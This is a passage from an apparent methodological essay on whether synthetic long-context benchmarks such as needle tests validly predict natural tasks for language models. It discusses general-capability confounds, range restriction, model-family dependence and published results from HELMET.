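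General capability adds much to the correlation between a synthetic and a natural score only if both loadings are large, because its contribution is their product, *ab*. The same picture puzzles had almost no correlation with the average of standard benchmarks. If a test's loading really is near 0.09, general capability contributes less than 0.1 to its correlation with any other test, so a high correlation would be hard to explain without a specific link.

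Measurement noise also lowers a loading. On a 100-question test, the score of a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, half the variance in the observed scores is noise. A loading that would otherwise be 0.90 then falls to 0.64, and the correlation that general capability produces falls from 0.765 to 0.54. The contribution of a specific link shrinks in the same proportion, so a low correlation may only be the result of too short a test.

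Floor and ceiling effects also distort correlations by bunching scores together. Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and took it as a sign that the two skills are nearly independent. I think a ceiling effect is at least as likely an explanation. MMLU-Pro is a recent test, so the models with scores on both tests are mostly recent, and their HumanEval scores bunch together near the top. HumanEval's correlation with MMLU, the older and easier knowledge test, was still 0.76 or more after Krakauer removed the trend over time. A narrower range of models can lower a correlation even without a ceiling.

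A negative *s* is harder to notice. With the original loadings and *s* = −0.5, the total correlation is still 0.65, which many benchmark developers would report as support for their test. Yet among models of equal general capability, those that did better on the synthetic task would tend to do worse on the natural one. This could happen if some models had been trained heavily on the synthetic format and less on other tasks as a result.

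Krakauer's data may contain such a case. Scores on school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated positively, but after he removed the first component, the residuals correlated at −0.80. That is far below the average of about −0.25 that removing the component produces by itself. The correlation was similar in two separate periods (−0.74 and −0.77), but each period has few models, and removing the component leaves little variance to correlate.

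### Scale, data and training as common causes

This holds whatever the general capability factor is, because the formula requires only a dimension that both tasks load on. Calling the factor a confound, however, implies that something real raises both scores, and for language models there is an obvious candidate.

A model improves at almost everything when developers make it bigger and train it for longer. Training compute closely tracked the first component within each model family that Ruan and colleagues studied. Developers choose the compute before anyone tests the finished model, so the scores can hardly have determined the compute. People have no comparable design parameter that strongly determines how well they do on most tests. Kearns argues that researchers who apply psychological methods to language models therefore end up measuring size and calling it a capability. When he included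 model size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared.

Kearns reports that in Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variance in the general factor, so size can't be the whole explanation. Models of the same size differ in training data quality, training length and what the developer did after training, all of which can raise many scores together. Release date is a proxy for most of these differences, and in Krakauer's data it accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. Developers also train on overlapping internet text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, which could improve many scores together without any single underlying ability.

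### Thomson's dice

Psychologists have known for over a century that a set of tests can appear to have a general factor when it has none. Spearman treated near-proportional columns in the table of correlations as proof of a general factor. If one factor explains all the correlations, and tests *X* and *Y* have loadings *a* and *b* on it, then *X* correlates with any third test at *a* times that test's loading, and *Y* at *b* times the same loading. The ratio between the two correlations is then *a*/*b* for every third test, so the columns are proportional.

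Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, refuted this with dice. Throw 20 dice and write down the total as a pupil's score on one test. Leave five of them on the table, throw 16 others, and count all 21 as the score on a second test. The scores correlate because of the five shared dice, and the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

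$$r = \frac{5}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} = 0.244$$

Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards two to five each, so nothing in the design resembled a general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the resulting correlations passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to begin to tell his design from one with a real general factor.

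Thomson chose the overlaps in his 1916 dice experiment deliberately, and acknowledged that they weren't random. But *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, an old textbook chapter that Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, argues that random overlap is enough to produce the same pattern of correlations. *A gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, traces how the dice experiment developed into a theory of "sampled bonds", tiny elements of the mind. In this theory, each test draws on a different selection of bonds.

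The theory can reproduce the one-factor example exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 independent elementary abilities, all equally important, and each task draws on a random selection of them. The synthetic task uses 810 and the natural task 722. By chance alone, about 585 will be in both selections, and the correlation is

$$\frac{585}{\sqrt{810 \times 722}} = 0.765$$

More generally, a task that uses a share *p* of the abilities behaves as if it had a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a general factor. A positive *s* then means that the two tasks have more abilities in common than they would if their abilities were selected at random.

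Thomson claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether general ability exists. Later psychologists objected to Thomson's theory itself. For instance, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few abilities. Brain damage also sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the rest intact. The first objection has some force for language models too. To reach a loading of 0.90, a needle test would have to use 81% of all the elementary abilities, which seems like a lot for finding one sentence. But a task that looks narrow to a person may still require much of what a language model has learned, including how to read the instruction and produce a sensible reply.

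### Skills that help one another grow

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another mechanism, which they call mutualism. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species in a lake can help each other to thrive. In their model of a developing mind, each mental process grows until it reaches a limit set by its own resources, and every other process raises that limit slightly. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. Growth stops when

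$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the final level of process *i*, $K_i$ is its own resource, and $M_{ij}$ is how much process *j* helps it.

Each of 1,000 simulated people had 16 processes with independently drawn resources, so nobody had a built-in general advantage. When the processes didn't help each other, their final levels didn't correlate. When each process helped every other slightly (all the *M*s equal to 0.05), the levels correlated at around 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted them well. In a third simulation, the processes didn't help each other but their resources correlated at 0.5, as they would if there were a general factor, and the results looked almost the same as in the second.

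Solving the equation for this case shows that each final level is proportional to the process's own resource plus 0.2 times the sum of all 16 resources. Every score includes that sum, so all the scores correlate, at 0.51. But the sum isn't a single capacity, since one person can have a high sum because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that their model with equal interactions is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no analysis of the final scores could distinguish the two.

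Researchers don't yet know whether anything like this happens inside a language model. Learning to program plausibly helps a model with logical reasoning, and vice versa. A table of scores from finished models can't show whether it does, for the same reason that the simulated scores couldn't. Researchers would have to track the skills during training, or train the model on one skill and see whether the others improve.

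### What "confound" implies

A developer who claims task-specific validity needs to compare the observed correlation with the one that general capability alone would predict. If two tasks correlate at 0.765 and their loadings on the general factor alone predict 0.765, the synthetic task is no more informative about the natural one than any other test with the same loading. This holds whether the loadings come from scale, from overlapping abilities or from skills that reinforced one another.

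*AGC-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning to creativity. Its tests cover six creative domains, and across 83 models a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. To check whether this factor was only general capability, the researchers statistically removed fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One factor still accounted for 76.8%, and they concluded that it was not just fluid reasoning. That conclusion is reasonable, but the factor could still partly reflect general capability, because fluid reasoning is only one part of it and any noise in measuring fluid reasoning leaves some of its influence in the scores. The same caution applies when researchers estimate *s* by removing general capability from a synthetic and a natural score.

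The accounts differ on whether general capability is a *confound*. If scale raises both scores, the term fits, because a third variable influences both tasks and neither task's skill needs to affect the other. In Thomson's theory, the tasks correlate because they use many of the same abilities, not because of a third variable. The developer's only problem is that they share just as many abilities with the trivia quiz. Under mutualism, the skill behind the synthetic task may have directly helped the skill behind the natural one develop.

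This matters most to a developer who wants to train on the synthetic task. If the correlation comes from scale or from overlapping abilities, training on the needle test improves answers about company reports only where it strengthens an ability that both tasks use. Under mutualism, the training could help with the reports and many other tasks. A researcher who subtracted the general factor would then remove part of the benefit the developer hoped for.

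## How the choice of models changes the correlation

A needle test's loading on general capability depends on how much the models in the sample differ in that capability. Two researchers using the same pair of tests can therefore get correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 just by testing different models.

### A narrow sample

The correlation between the two tasks falls if a developer tests only the current leading models, because these differ much less in general capability than all existing models do. This happens even though neither task has changed. Statisticians call it range restriction. Universities see it when they admit students by an entrance exam and then find that exam results hardly predict grades among those admitted.

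Let *k* be the standard deviation of general capability in the sample, as a fraction of its value in the full population. If the specific parts keep their old spread, the correlation becomes

$$r_k = \frac{ab\,k^2 + s\sqrt{1-a^2}\sqrt{1-b^2}}{\sqrt{a^2k^2 + 1 - a^2}\;\sqrt{b^2k^2 + 1 - b^2}}$$

Take the earlier loadings, *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.85, and a sample with *k* = 0.4, so that *k*² = 0.16.

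- The variance of the synthetic score falls from 1 to 0.81 × 0.16 + 0.19 = 0.320.
- The variance of the natural score falls from 1 to 0.7225 × 0.16 + 0.2775 = 0.393.
- General capability contributes 0.765 × 0.16 = 0.122 to the covariance.
- A specific correlation of *s* = 0.5 contributes 0.115, as it did before.

With no specific link, the correlation is 0.122 / √(0.320 × 0.393), or 0.35. With the specific link, it is (0.122 + 0.115) / √(0.320 × 0.393), or 0.67.

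| Spread of general capability (*k*) | No specific link | *s* = 0.5 | Models needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 71 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 42 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 30 |

The last column gives the number of independent models that a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by Fisher's transformation.

A narrow sample makes the two hypotheses easier to tell apart, although developers usually treat it as a nuisance because it lowers their correlation. A substantial specific link raises the correlation by 0.32 in the narrow sample, but by only 0.115 in the full population. If all the models had the same general capability, the correlation would equal *s*.

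Discarding the weakest and strongest models after testing them makes the link harder to detect. If general capability follows a normal distribution, a middle band with 0.4 of the original spread contains about 53% of the models. A study that starts with 62 models and keeps only those in the band has 33 left, and its chance of detecting the link falls from 80% to about 69%. A narrow sample helps researchers who have yet to run the tests. If they can test only 40 models, for example, 40 of similar capability are a better choice than 40 that range from the weakest to the strongest.

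Measurement error also matters more in a narrow sample. Suppose scores on a 100-question synthetic test have a standard deviation of 15 points in the full population. Measurement error of 4.6 points, as in the earlier example, makes up about 9% of the variance. In the narrow sample the standard deviation falls to 8.5 points, and the same error makes up 29%. The test would need about 400 questions to bring the error's share back to 9%. A program can write the extra synthetic questions in seconds, but the natural test also needs more questions, which take people time to produce.

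*STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, proves that the expected disagreement between the rankings of two comparable benchmarks shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow. The rate depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart, so two long benchmarks can still rank models differently if two of the models perform almost equally well.

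### Benchmark agreement testing

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, used real scores to measure how a narrow sample of models affects the correlation between benchmarks. They coined the term "benchmark agreement testing" for the common practice of defending a new benchmark by its correlation with an established one. Their data cover more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, up to January 2024. The models are old, but the effects don't depend on any particular generation of models.

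The team mostly used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau tends to be lower than other correlations. When the two benchmarks' scores are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.765 corresponds to a tau of 0.55, and Perlitz and colleagues found a similar gap of about 0.2 in their data. A fixed threshold for "high agreement", such as 0.8, is therefore much harder to meet with tau.

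The team compared random samples of models with sets of adjacently ranked models. Benchmarks agreed less on the adjacent models, and the gap widened as the sets got smaller. The team attributes this to noise, since models with similar scores can easily swap places. Noise is probably part of the explanation, but the one-factor model predicts lower agreement even when scores are measured perfectly. Among models of similar general capability, each model's particular strengths account for more of the differences in scores, and two benchmarks may not measure the same strengths.

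Tau also varied widely between small samples of models, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25 across random sets of only a few models. The correlation between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models. Correlations also depended on the reference benchmark. On samples of 20 models, Chatbot Arena's correlation was 0.87 with MT-Bench but only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard.

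Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones, on at least ten randomly chosen models that cover the whole range, and repeating the comparison on groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They also recommend replacing the fixed threshold for agreement with one set one standard deviation below the average correlation of many other benchmarks with the same reference. The recommendations on references, models and thresholds cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

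These rules make the estimate steadier, but it can still be an estimate of general capability. A random sample of models from the whole range keeps the full effect of the general factor in the correlation. The new threshold is also easy to pass. If the correlations followed a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks would pass it, including a trivia quiz with a typical loading on the general factor. The results for neighbouring models are more informative about a specific link between two benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues themselves warn against treating strong models' success at many tasks as evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

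### Correcting for range restriction

Psychologists have a standard way to undo range restriction. The best-known equation, Thorndike's case 2, dates from 1949 and estimates the correlation in the full population from the one in a selected sample. In the form given in the documentation of the Personality Project's *rangeCorrection*, a function for statistical software, but with shorter notation, it is

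$$R = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2U^2}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation in the sample. *U* is the standard deviation of the synthetic scores in the full population, divided by their standard deviation in the sample.

Suppose a developer runs the natural task only on models whose synthetic scores lie in a narrow band, with 0.4 times the original spread, so that *U* = 2.5. If the full correlation is 0.765, the correlation in the sample will be about 0.43. Putting 0.43 into the equation gives 1.07 / 1.40, or about 0.765, which is the full correlation.

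The equation works because choosing models by their synthetic scores changes neither the slope of the regression line nor how widely the natural scores scatter around it. This requires a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere, and a ceiling on either test breaks both conditions. It also requires selection on the synthetic score alone, as Le and Schmidt (2006) stress in their work on hiring and admissions.

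Researchers rarely choose language models that way. They take the ones that are recent, well known or affordable, which amounts to selecting on something close to general capability. *Indirect Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula for how much such a choice narrows the synthetic scores:

$$u_X = \sqrt{\rho_{XZ}^2 u_Z^2 - \rho_{XZ}^2 + 1}$$

where *Z* is the variable that determines selection, $\rho_{XZ}$ is its correlation with the synthetic score, and each *u* is a spread in the sample as a fraction of the full one. With a loading of 0.90 and a spread of 0.4 in general capability, $u_X$ is 0.565, so *U* is 1.77. Case 2 then turns the narrow sample's 0.35 into 0.55, well short of the true 0.765. With the specific link, it turns 0.67 into 0.85, close to the true 0.88. The corrected numbers therefore exaggerate how much the specific link adds in the full population.

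Thorndike also gave an equation for selection on a third variable, which needs measurements of that variable. A later method, case IV, doesn't need them, but it assumes that the unobserved variable is unrelated to performance once the predictor is taken into account. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that nobody can test this assumption. For benchmarks, it would mean that general capability doesn't help predict the natural score once the synthetic score is known. This is false if the two tasks have no link apart from general capability, because the natural score then depends on general capability and the synthetic score is only an imperfect measure of it. Case IV therefore assumes from the start that the explanation the developer needs to rule out is false.

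Correcting a correlation for range restriction can mislead even when the correction is accurate. Suppose a developer finds a correlation of 0.35 among similar models, corrects it for range restriction, and reports 0.765, which is the right value for the full population. In this example, general capability alone produces both correlations, so the correction only restores the confounding that the narrow sample had reduced.

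An employer has good reason to make such a correction, because a hiring test has to work on all applicants, not just those who were hired. The same reason applies to someone who wants to predict rankings on natural benchmarks across all models. But anyone claiming task-specific validity should leave the correlation uncorrected and compare it with the correlation that general capability alone would produce in that sample.

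### Models released years apart

Pooling old and new models raises the correlation because it widens the range of general capability. In the first row of the earlier table, general capability varies twice as much as in the original population, and two tasks with no specific link correlate at 0.93. A wide range can produce a high correlation even between tasks that depend only weakly on general capability. If two tasks each have a loading of 0.50, general capability makes them correlate at 0.25. If its spread doubles, they correlate at 0.57, and if it triples, at 0.75.

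Epoch AI notes that its scores for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two correctly. Its scores for Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, cover only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks may well rank those models differently. Epoch AI adds that wide time ranges help to explain some high correlations for benchmarks on which current models do differ, including METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

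The effect is easy to overlook in a table of correlations because each correlation uses only the models that have scores on both benchmarks. The models behind one correlation may have been released over six years, and those behind the next over ten months. If the report questions correlate at 0.90 with the needle test but at only 0.70 with the trivia quiz, the difference may just be due to older models in the needle test's sample. A fair comparison requires the developer to compute both correlations on the same models.

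Comparing only models released in the same period removes much of this inflation. *One Capability or Many?* recommends this for buyers, who usually choose between models on sale at the same time.

### Pooled and within-family correlations

A model family is a group of models that share a developer, architecture or training recipe. The boundaries between families aren't sharp, so some researchers use a mechanical rule. For instance, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) puts models in the same family if they come from the same organisation and have the same series name.

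Consider three invented families, each with four sizes. Every cell gives the synthetic score first and the natural score second.

| Family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 53, 39 | 47, 43 | 47, 37 | 53, 41 |
| Birch | 64, 52 | 68, 58 | 62, 58 | 66, 52 |
| Cedar | 77, 61 | 83, 57 | 83, 63 | 77, 59 |

Across all 12 models, the Pearson correlation is 0.90 and Spearman's rho is 0.83. Within each family, both are exactly zero. The whole correlation comes from differences between families, since Cedar scores higher than Birch, and Birch higher than Ash, on both tasks. Cedar's developer may have had better data, more computing power or more experience, and any of these could raise both scores. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation to choose between two Cedar models would do no better than chance.

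*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) makes this split for a different kind of family. It uses 21 dataset versions from seven families to compare scores meant to predict how useful a synthetic image dataset will be. The researchers correlated the family averages, then subtracted each family's average from its members and correlated what remained. The paper's SADGE score had a correlation of 0.89 between families and 0.52 within them. A score from an existing image-matching method had correlations of 0.68 and 0.24, so most of its success came from putting the families in the right order.

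A high correlation within families doesn't prove a specific link either. In the next table, the families, their quirks and their average scores are the same as before, but each step up in size now adds 8 points to the synthetic score and 6 to the natural one.

| Family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 41, 30 | 43, 40 | 51, 40 | 65, 50 |
| Birch | 52, 43 | 64, 55 | 66, 61 | 78, 61 |
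| Cedar | 65, 52 | 79, 54 | 87, 66 | 89, 68 |

The correlations are now 0.90 for Ash, 0.89 for Birch and 0.90 for Cedar. After subtracting the effect of size, the remaining differences are the same as those in the first table, and their correlation is zero in every family. The three high correlations are therefore not independent confirmations, though a developer might present them that way.

Ruan and colleagues found that capability closely tracks training compute within each model family, so real families probably resemble the second table more than the first. Published validations sometimes carry this risk. Perlitz and colleagues mention a benchmark whose developers checked it on six models of only three sizes (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters), so size could have produced much of whatever agreement they found.

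Pooling models can change the sign of a correlation, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, correlated at about 0.50 across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 models. They attribute the reversal to model size and warn that such negative correlations are specific to the group of models. The correlation between BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro was more stable, ranging from 0.88 to 0.97 across all seven groups they examined.

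Selecting models with similar averages on the synthetic and natural tasks can itself create a negative correlation, because among models with the same average, one that scores higher on the first task must score lower on the second. In the running example with no specific link, narrowing the average to 0.4 of its original spread lowers the correlation to 0.09, compared with 0.35 for the same narrowing of general capability. The correlation turns negative when the average is narrowed to less than about 0.36 of its original spread. Researchers who want "equally capable" models should therefore select them using an index that contains neither task.

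### How many independent models there are

Families also make a correlation look more precise than it is. The formula for the standard error counts every model as a fresh observation, but the second Cedar model tells us little that the first one hadn't. A rough adjustment for testing whether two scores correlate at all is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c_X\,c_Y}$$

where *m* is the number of models per family, and $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are the correlations between members of one family on each task. In the first family table these are about 0.96 and 0.93, so the 12 models are worth 12 / 3.66, or about 3.3 independent ones. Fisher's standard error divides by the square root of *n* − 3, so at 3.3 it is too large to be of any use.

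Many leaderboards now list one model several times, with different limits on how long it may reason before it answers. These rows are even less independent than rows for different models from the same family. Across 12 independent models, as calculated earlier, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval that starts at 0.62, well below the 0.765 due to general capability alone. If the leaderboard lists each model at three settings with almost identical scores, a developer has 36 rows, and the same calculation gives an interval that starts at 0.78. Because this is above 0.765, the specific link now looks statistically significant, although the developer has learned nothing new. In *One Capability or Many?*, the 96 rows with complete scores came from only 89 distinct models. Reasoning settings that do change the scores cause a different problem, because more reasoning can raise scores on both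 benchmarks, just as a larger model size does. Comparisons within one base model can be useful, but they need a separate study design.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that 17 models that read both text and images have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. This effective number is relevant to anyone who lets the 17 models vote on an answer, but it doesn't show that a correlation across them rests on only three observations. Most of the loss comes from something that all the models share, such as finding the same questions hard. The average correlation between two models' right and wrong answers, question by question, was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. If every pair had correlated at 0.53, with no family structure, the paper's formula would have given 3.1 voters instead of the reported 2.86.

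Keeping only one model per family doesn't guarantee that the models are independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar mistakes if they share a provider or base architecture, or are similar in size. More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

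### Resampling whole families

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each model family and correlate the averages. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates among copies of one model, does this for seven families and gets a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Leaving out one family at a time never brought it below 0.83, and splitting the Qwen family into three generations gave 0.88. The correlation was still 0.77 after adjusting for the models' initial accuracy, but with only seven observations, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 9% of the time.

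Resampling keeps all the individual scores. In an ordinary bootstrap, the researcher draws models at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one, and then recomputes the correlation. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the models belong to families, the researcher draws whole families instead of single models. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) did this 10,000 times with 16 families of datasets.

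That study also compared algorithms from six families. Its researchers considered six too few for a bootstrap, so they left out each family in turn instead. The three families in the first invented table show the problem with bootstrapping so few. A bootstrap draws three families with replacement, and 3 of the 27 equally likely draws pick the same family every time, which makes the correlation zero. Because this happens in 11% of draws, the 95% interval extends down to zero even though the pooled correlation is 0.90.

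Leaving out one model family at a time can show which results depend on a particular developer. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used 29 models from 17 families to test how well proxy benchmarks predict scores on tests written in the target language. In four of its seven pairings, the correlation kept its direction and statistical significance whichever family the researchers left out. Two other correlations were positive in the full sample but depended on the choice of models, and one was never significant.

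A correlation can be imprecise even if it barely changes when any one model is left out. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. The ranking of 12 models on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. Leaving out any one model never brought this below 0.90, but the lower end of the bootstrap interval was 0.50. Leaving out one model at a time is also a weak check on family effects, because other models from the same family stay in the sample.

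### Family intercepts

A regression can account for family and size by giving each family its own starting level, called an intercept, and using a slope to describe how scores rise with size. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, lets both the intercept and the slope vary by family. It explains that the regression would otherwise treat related observations as independent and produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

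Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, use family intercepts to predict how a large model will perform before anyone has trained it. They assume that a few underlying skills explain all the benchmark scores. For family *i* and skill *k*, the level of the skill is

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log(\text{size}) + \beta_{k2}\log(\text{tokens}) + \beta_{k3}\log(\text{size})\log(\text{tokens})$$

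where "tokens" is the amount of training text. The intercept $\alpha_{ik}$ measures how efficiently a family turns computing power into the skill, and it absorbs everything particular to the family, such as the quality of its data. The slopes $\beta$ are the same for all families. This makes the method practical, because a family needs only one tested model to get its intercept. Separate slopes for each family would need several models of different sizes.

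Maia Polo and colleagues also avoided testing their predictions on models related to those in the training set. They gave base models and their instruction-trained versions separate intercepts, but whenever one group was in the test set, they kept the other out of the training set. They also didn't test predictions for Llama 2 if the training set contained Llama 3. Without such rules, a method can seem to predict a new model well because its training set included a closely related one.

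*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly models a hidden ability shared by all models in a family. It assumes that, given this ability, the scores of different models in the family are independent. That may be reasonable for models trained separately in several sizes, but it is doubtful for a base model and a version of it with a little extra training.

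To look for a specific link between the two tasks, a researcher can subtract the family intercept and the effect of size from both scores and correlate what remains. In both invented tables this correctly gives zero. But subtracting the family intercepts can also remove a real link. For example, Cedar's developer may have trained its models on long documents, which improved both their needle scores and their answers about company reports. The link would then appear mainly in the differences between families, and subtracting the intercepts would remove it along with the general advantage of a better training recipe.

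Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by estimating one correlation between language families and another within them. This uses both kinds of evidence but needs a lot of data. For one pair of grammatical traits, the estimated correlation within families was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

### A family tree of models

Grouping models by family treats all members as equally closely related, but a base model is closer to its own instruction-trained version than to a model in the same family ten times its size. Biologists met the same problem when comparing species. Two ape species may both have large brains and long lives because they inherited both traits from a common ancestor, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence that the traits are correlated.

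In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution called independent contrasts. It takes two closest relatives on the family tree and calculates the difference between them in each trait. Those differences arose after the two species split, so they don't depend on what the species inherited from their common ancestor. The method then replaces the pair with an estimate of that ancestor and repeats the step further down the tree. It divides each difference by the square root of the evolutionary distance it spans, because distant relatives have had more time to diverge. Twelve species give 11 of these scaled differences, or contrasts, which are independent of one another if the traits evolved by random drift along the tree. The biologist then checks whether the contrasts in one trait correlate with the contrasts in the other.

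For language models, researchers would first need the tree. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds one from models' behavior, using a standard method from biology that joins the closest relatives step by step. The tree was built without release dates, but it generally reproduced the known history, such as the line from Llama 2 to Llama 3. However, models can also inherit in ways that most animals can't, because developers train models on the output of a competitor's and hobbyists merge two models into one. The true history is therefore a network rather than a tree.

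Independent contrasts also correct only for relatedness. In the second invented table, the larger of two siblings usually does better on both tasks, so the contrasts would correlate strongly because of size. A researcher would still have to remove general capability, even with a perfect family tree.

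## What published comparisons of synthetic and natural tasks found

Most comparisons of synthetic and natural tasks involve long inputs, where realistic tests are hardest to build. Later papers often cite HELMET, a 2024 benchmark from Yen and colleagues, as evidence that synthetic tasks poorly predict performance on natural tasks. Its correlations come from 35 instruction-tuned models given inputs of 128,000 tokens. The models varied widely in capability, from small open models to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

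### HELMET

The natural tasks fall into six categories: answering questions from retrieved passages, answering with citations, ordering passages by relevance, learning to label texts from thousands of examples, answering questions about books and scripts, and summarising novels and legal cases. Yen and colleagues compared synthetic tasks with these and found that:

- The plain needle test correlated at 0.8 or less with every realistic category.
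- The average score on RULER, a popular collection of program-generated tasks, stayed below 0.85 with each category.
- Harder needle tests, which surround the target with similar false needles, did better.
- Question answering from retrieved passages did best. Scores on one such task rose almost in a straight line with scores on questions about novels.

They concluded that simple synthetic tasks predict real performance poorly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks, so whether a correlation of 0.8 is poor depends on the comparison. But 0.8 was the upper limit for the needle test, and its typical correlation was lower.

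The retrieved-passage questions may have succeeded because they partly test what a model already knows. They come from collections such as TriviaQA, and a model may know an answer without finding the passage that contains it.

All these correlations are between long-input tasks, so there is no general-capability baseline. But the paper reports category scores for 22 models, which allow a rough check. The table gives Spearman's rho, calculated from those scores, between four possible predictors and two natural tasks at 128,000 tokens.

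| Predictor | Questions about books and scripts | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall, 128,000 tokens | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Questions on retrieved passages, 128,000 tokens | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ordering passages, 8,000 tokens | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Learning from many examples, 128,000 tokens | −0.02 | −0.26 |

Ordering passages at 8,000 tokens differs from both natural tasks and uses a sixteenth of the text, yet it predicts both at least as well as synthetic recall at full length. A model's average over all seven HELMET categories at 8,000 tokens does about as well (correlations of 0.66 and 0.79). Twenty-two models, many of them related, are too few to show that the short task is the better predictor. But synthetic recall has no visible advantage, even though Yen and colleagues chose the four recall tasks partly for their high correlations with realistic tasks.

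The last row is an exception to the usual pattern of positive correlations. Several open models beat the commercial ones at learning from many examples. Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may harm this ability. Greater general capability evidently doesn't raise scores on every long-input task.

### Scores near 0 or 100

Yen and colleagues attribute the plain needle test's weak correlations to how few models scored in the middle. Most found the needle either nearly every time or almost never.

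In the paper's detailed results for seven models, models with similar needle scores differed widely at ordering passages. Five scored 100% on the needle test at 128,000 tokens, but their scores for ordering passages ranged from 5.9 to 50.0. The other two both scored about 36% on the needle test, yet one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was the best of the seven at ordering passages, and the other, a Qwen2 model, was the worst.

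Ties also limit how high a rank correlation can go. Suppose a share *p* of the models pass a test completely and the rest fail completely. Even if every model that passes is better at the natural task than every model that fails, Spearman's rho in a large sample can't exceed

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The maximum rank correlation between a pass/fail test and a benchmark that ranks models without ties is 0.87 if half the models pass the test, 0.69 if 80% pass, and 0.38 if 95% pass. So a needle test that nearly every model passes can't correlate strongly with such a benchmark, but if about half the models pass, a correlation of 0.8 is close to the maximum.

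A harder test fixes saturation. Adding false needles spread the models' scores out between 0 and 100%, and the correlations rose. Saturation has continued since then. *CoPE* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for every method on two RULER tasks, despite clear gaps on realistic ones. But Jain and Velingker found that frontier models of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on several of their baseline tasks and then fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Saturation therefore affects a particular version of a synthetic task at a particular time, and a program can usually generate a harder version.

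Scores near zero have a different cause. Mistral-Nemo scored 99.9% on synthetic recall at 8,000 tokens and 14.6% at 128,000, so it can do the task but fails at that length. Seven of the 22 models in the table scored about 50% or less on recall at 128,000 tokens. Without them, the correlation between recall and questions about books falls from 0.55 to −0.01, while the correlation for retrieved-passage questions is still 0.68. Dropping models with low recall scores would lower the correlation with book questions anyway, and with 15 models its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. Still, in this sample the recall score mostly separates models that work at 128,000 tokens from models that don't.

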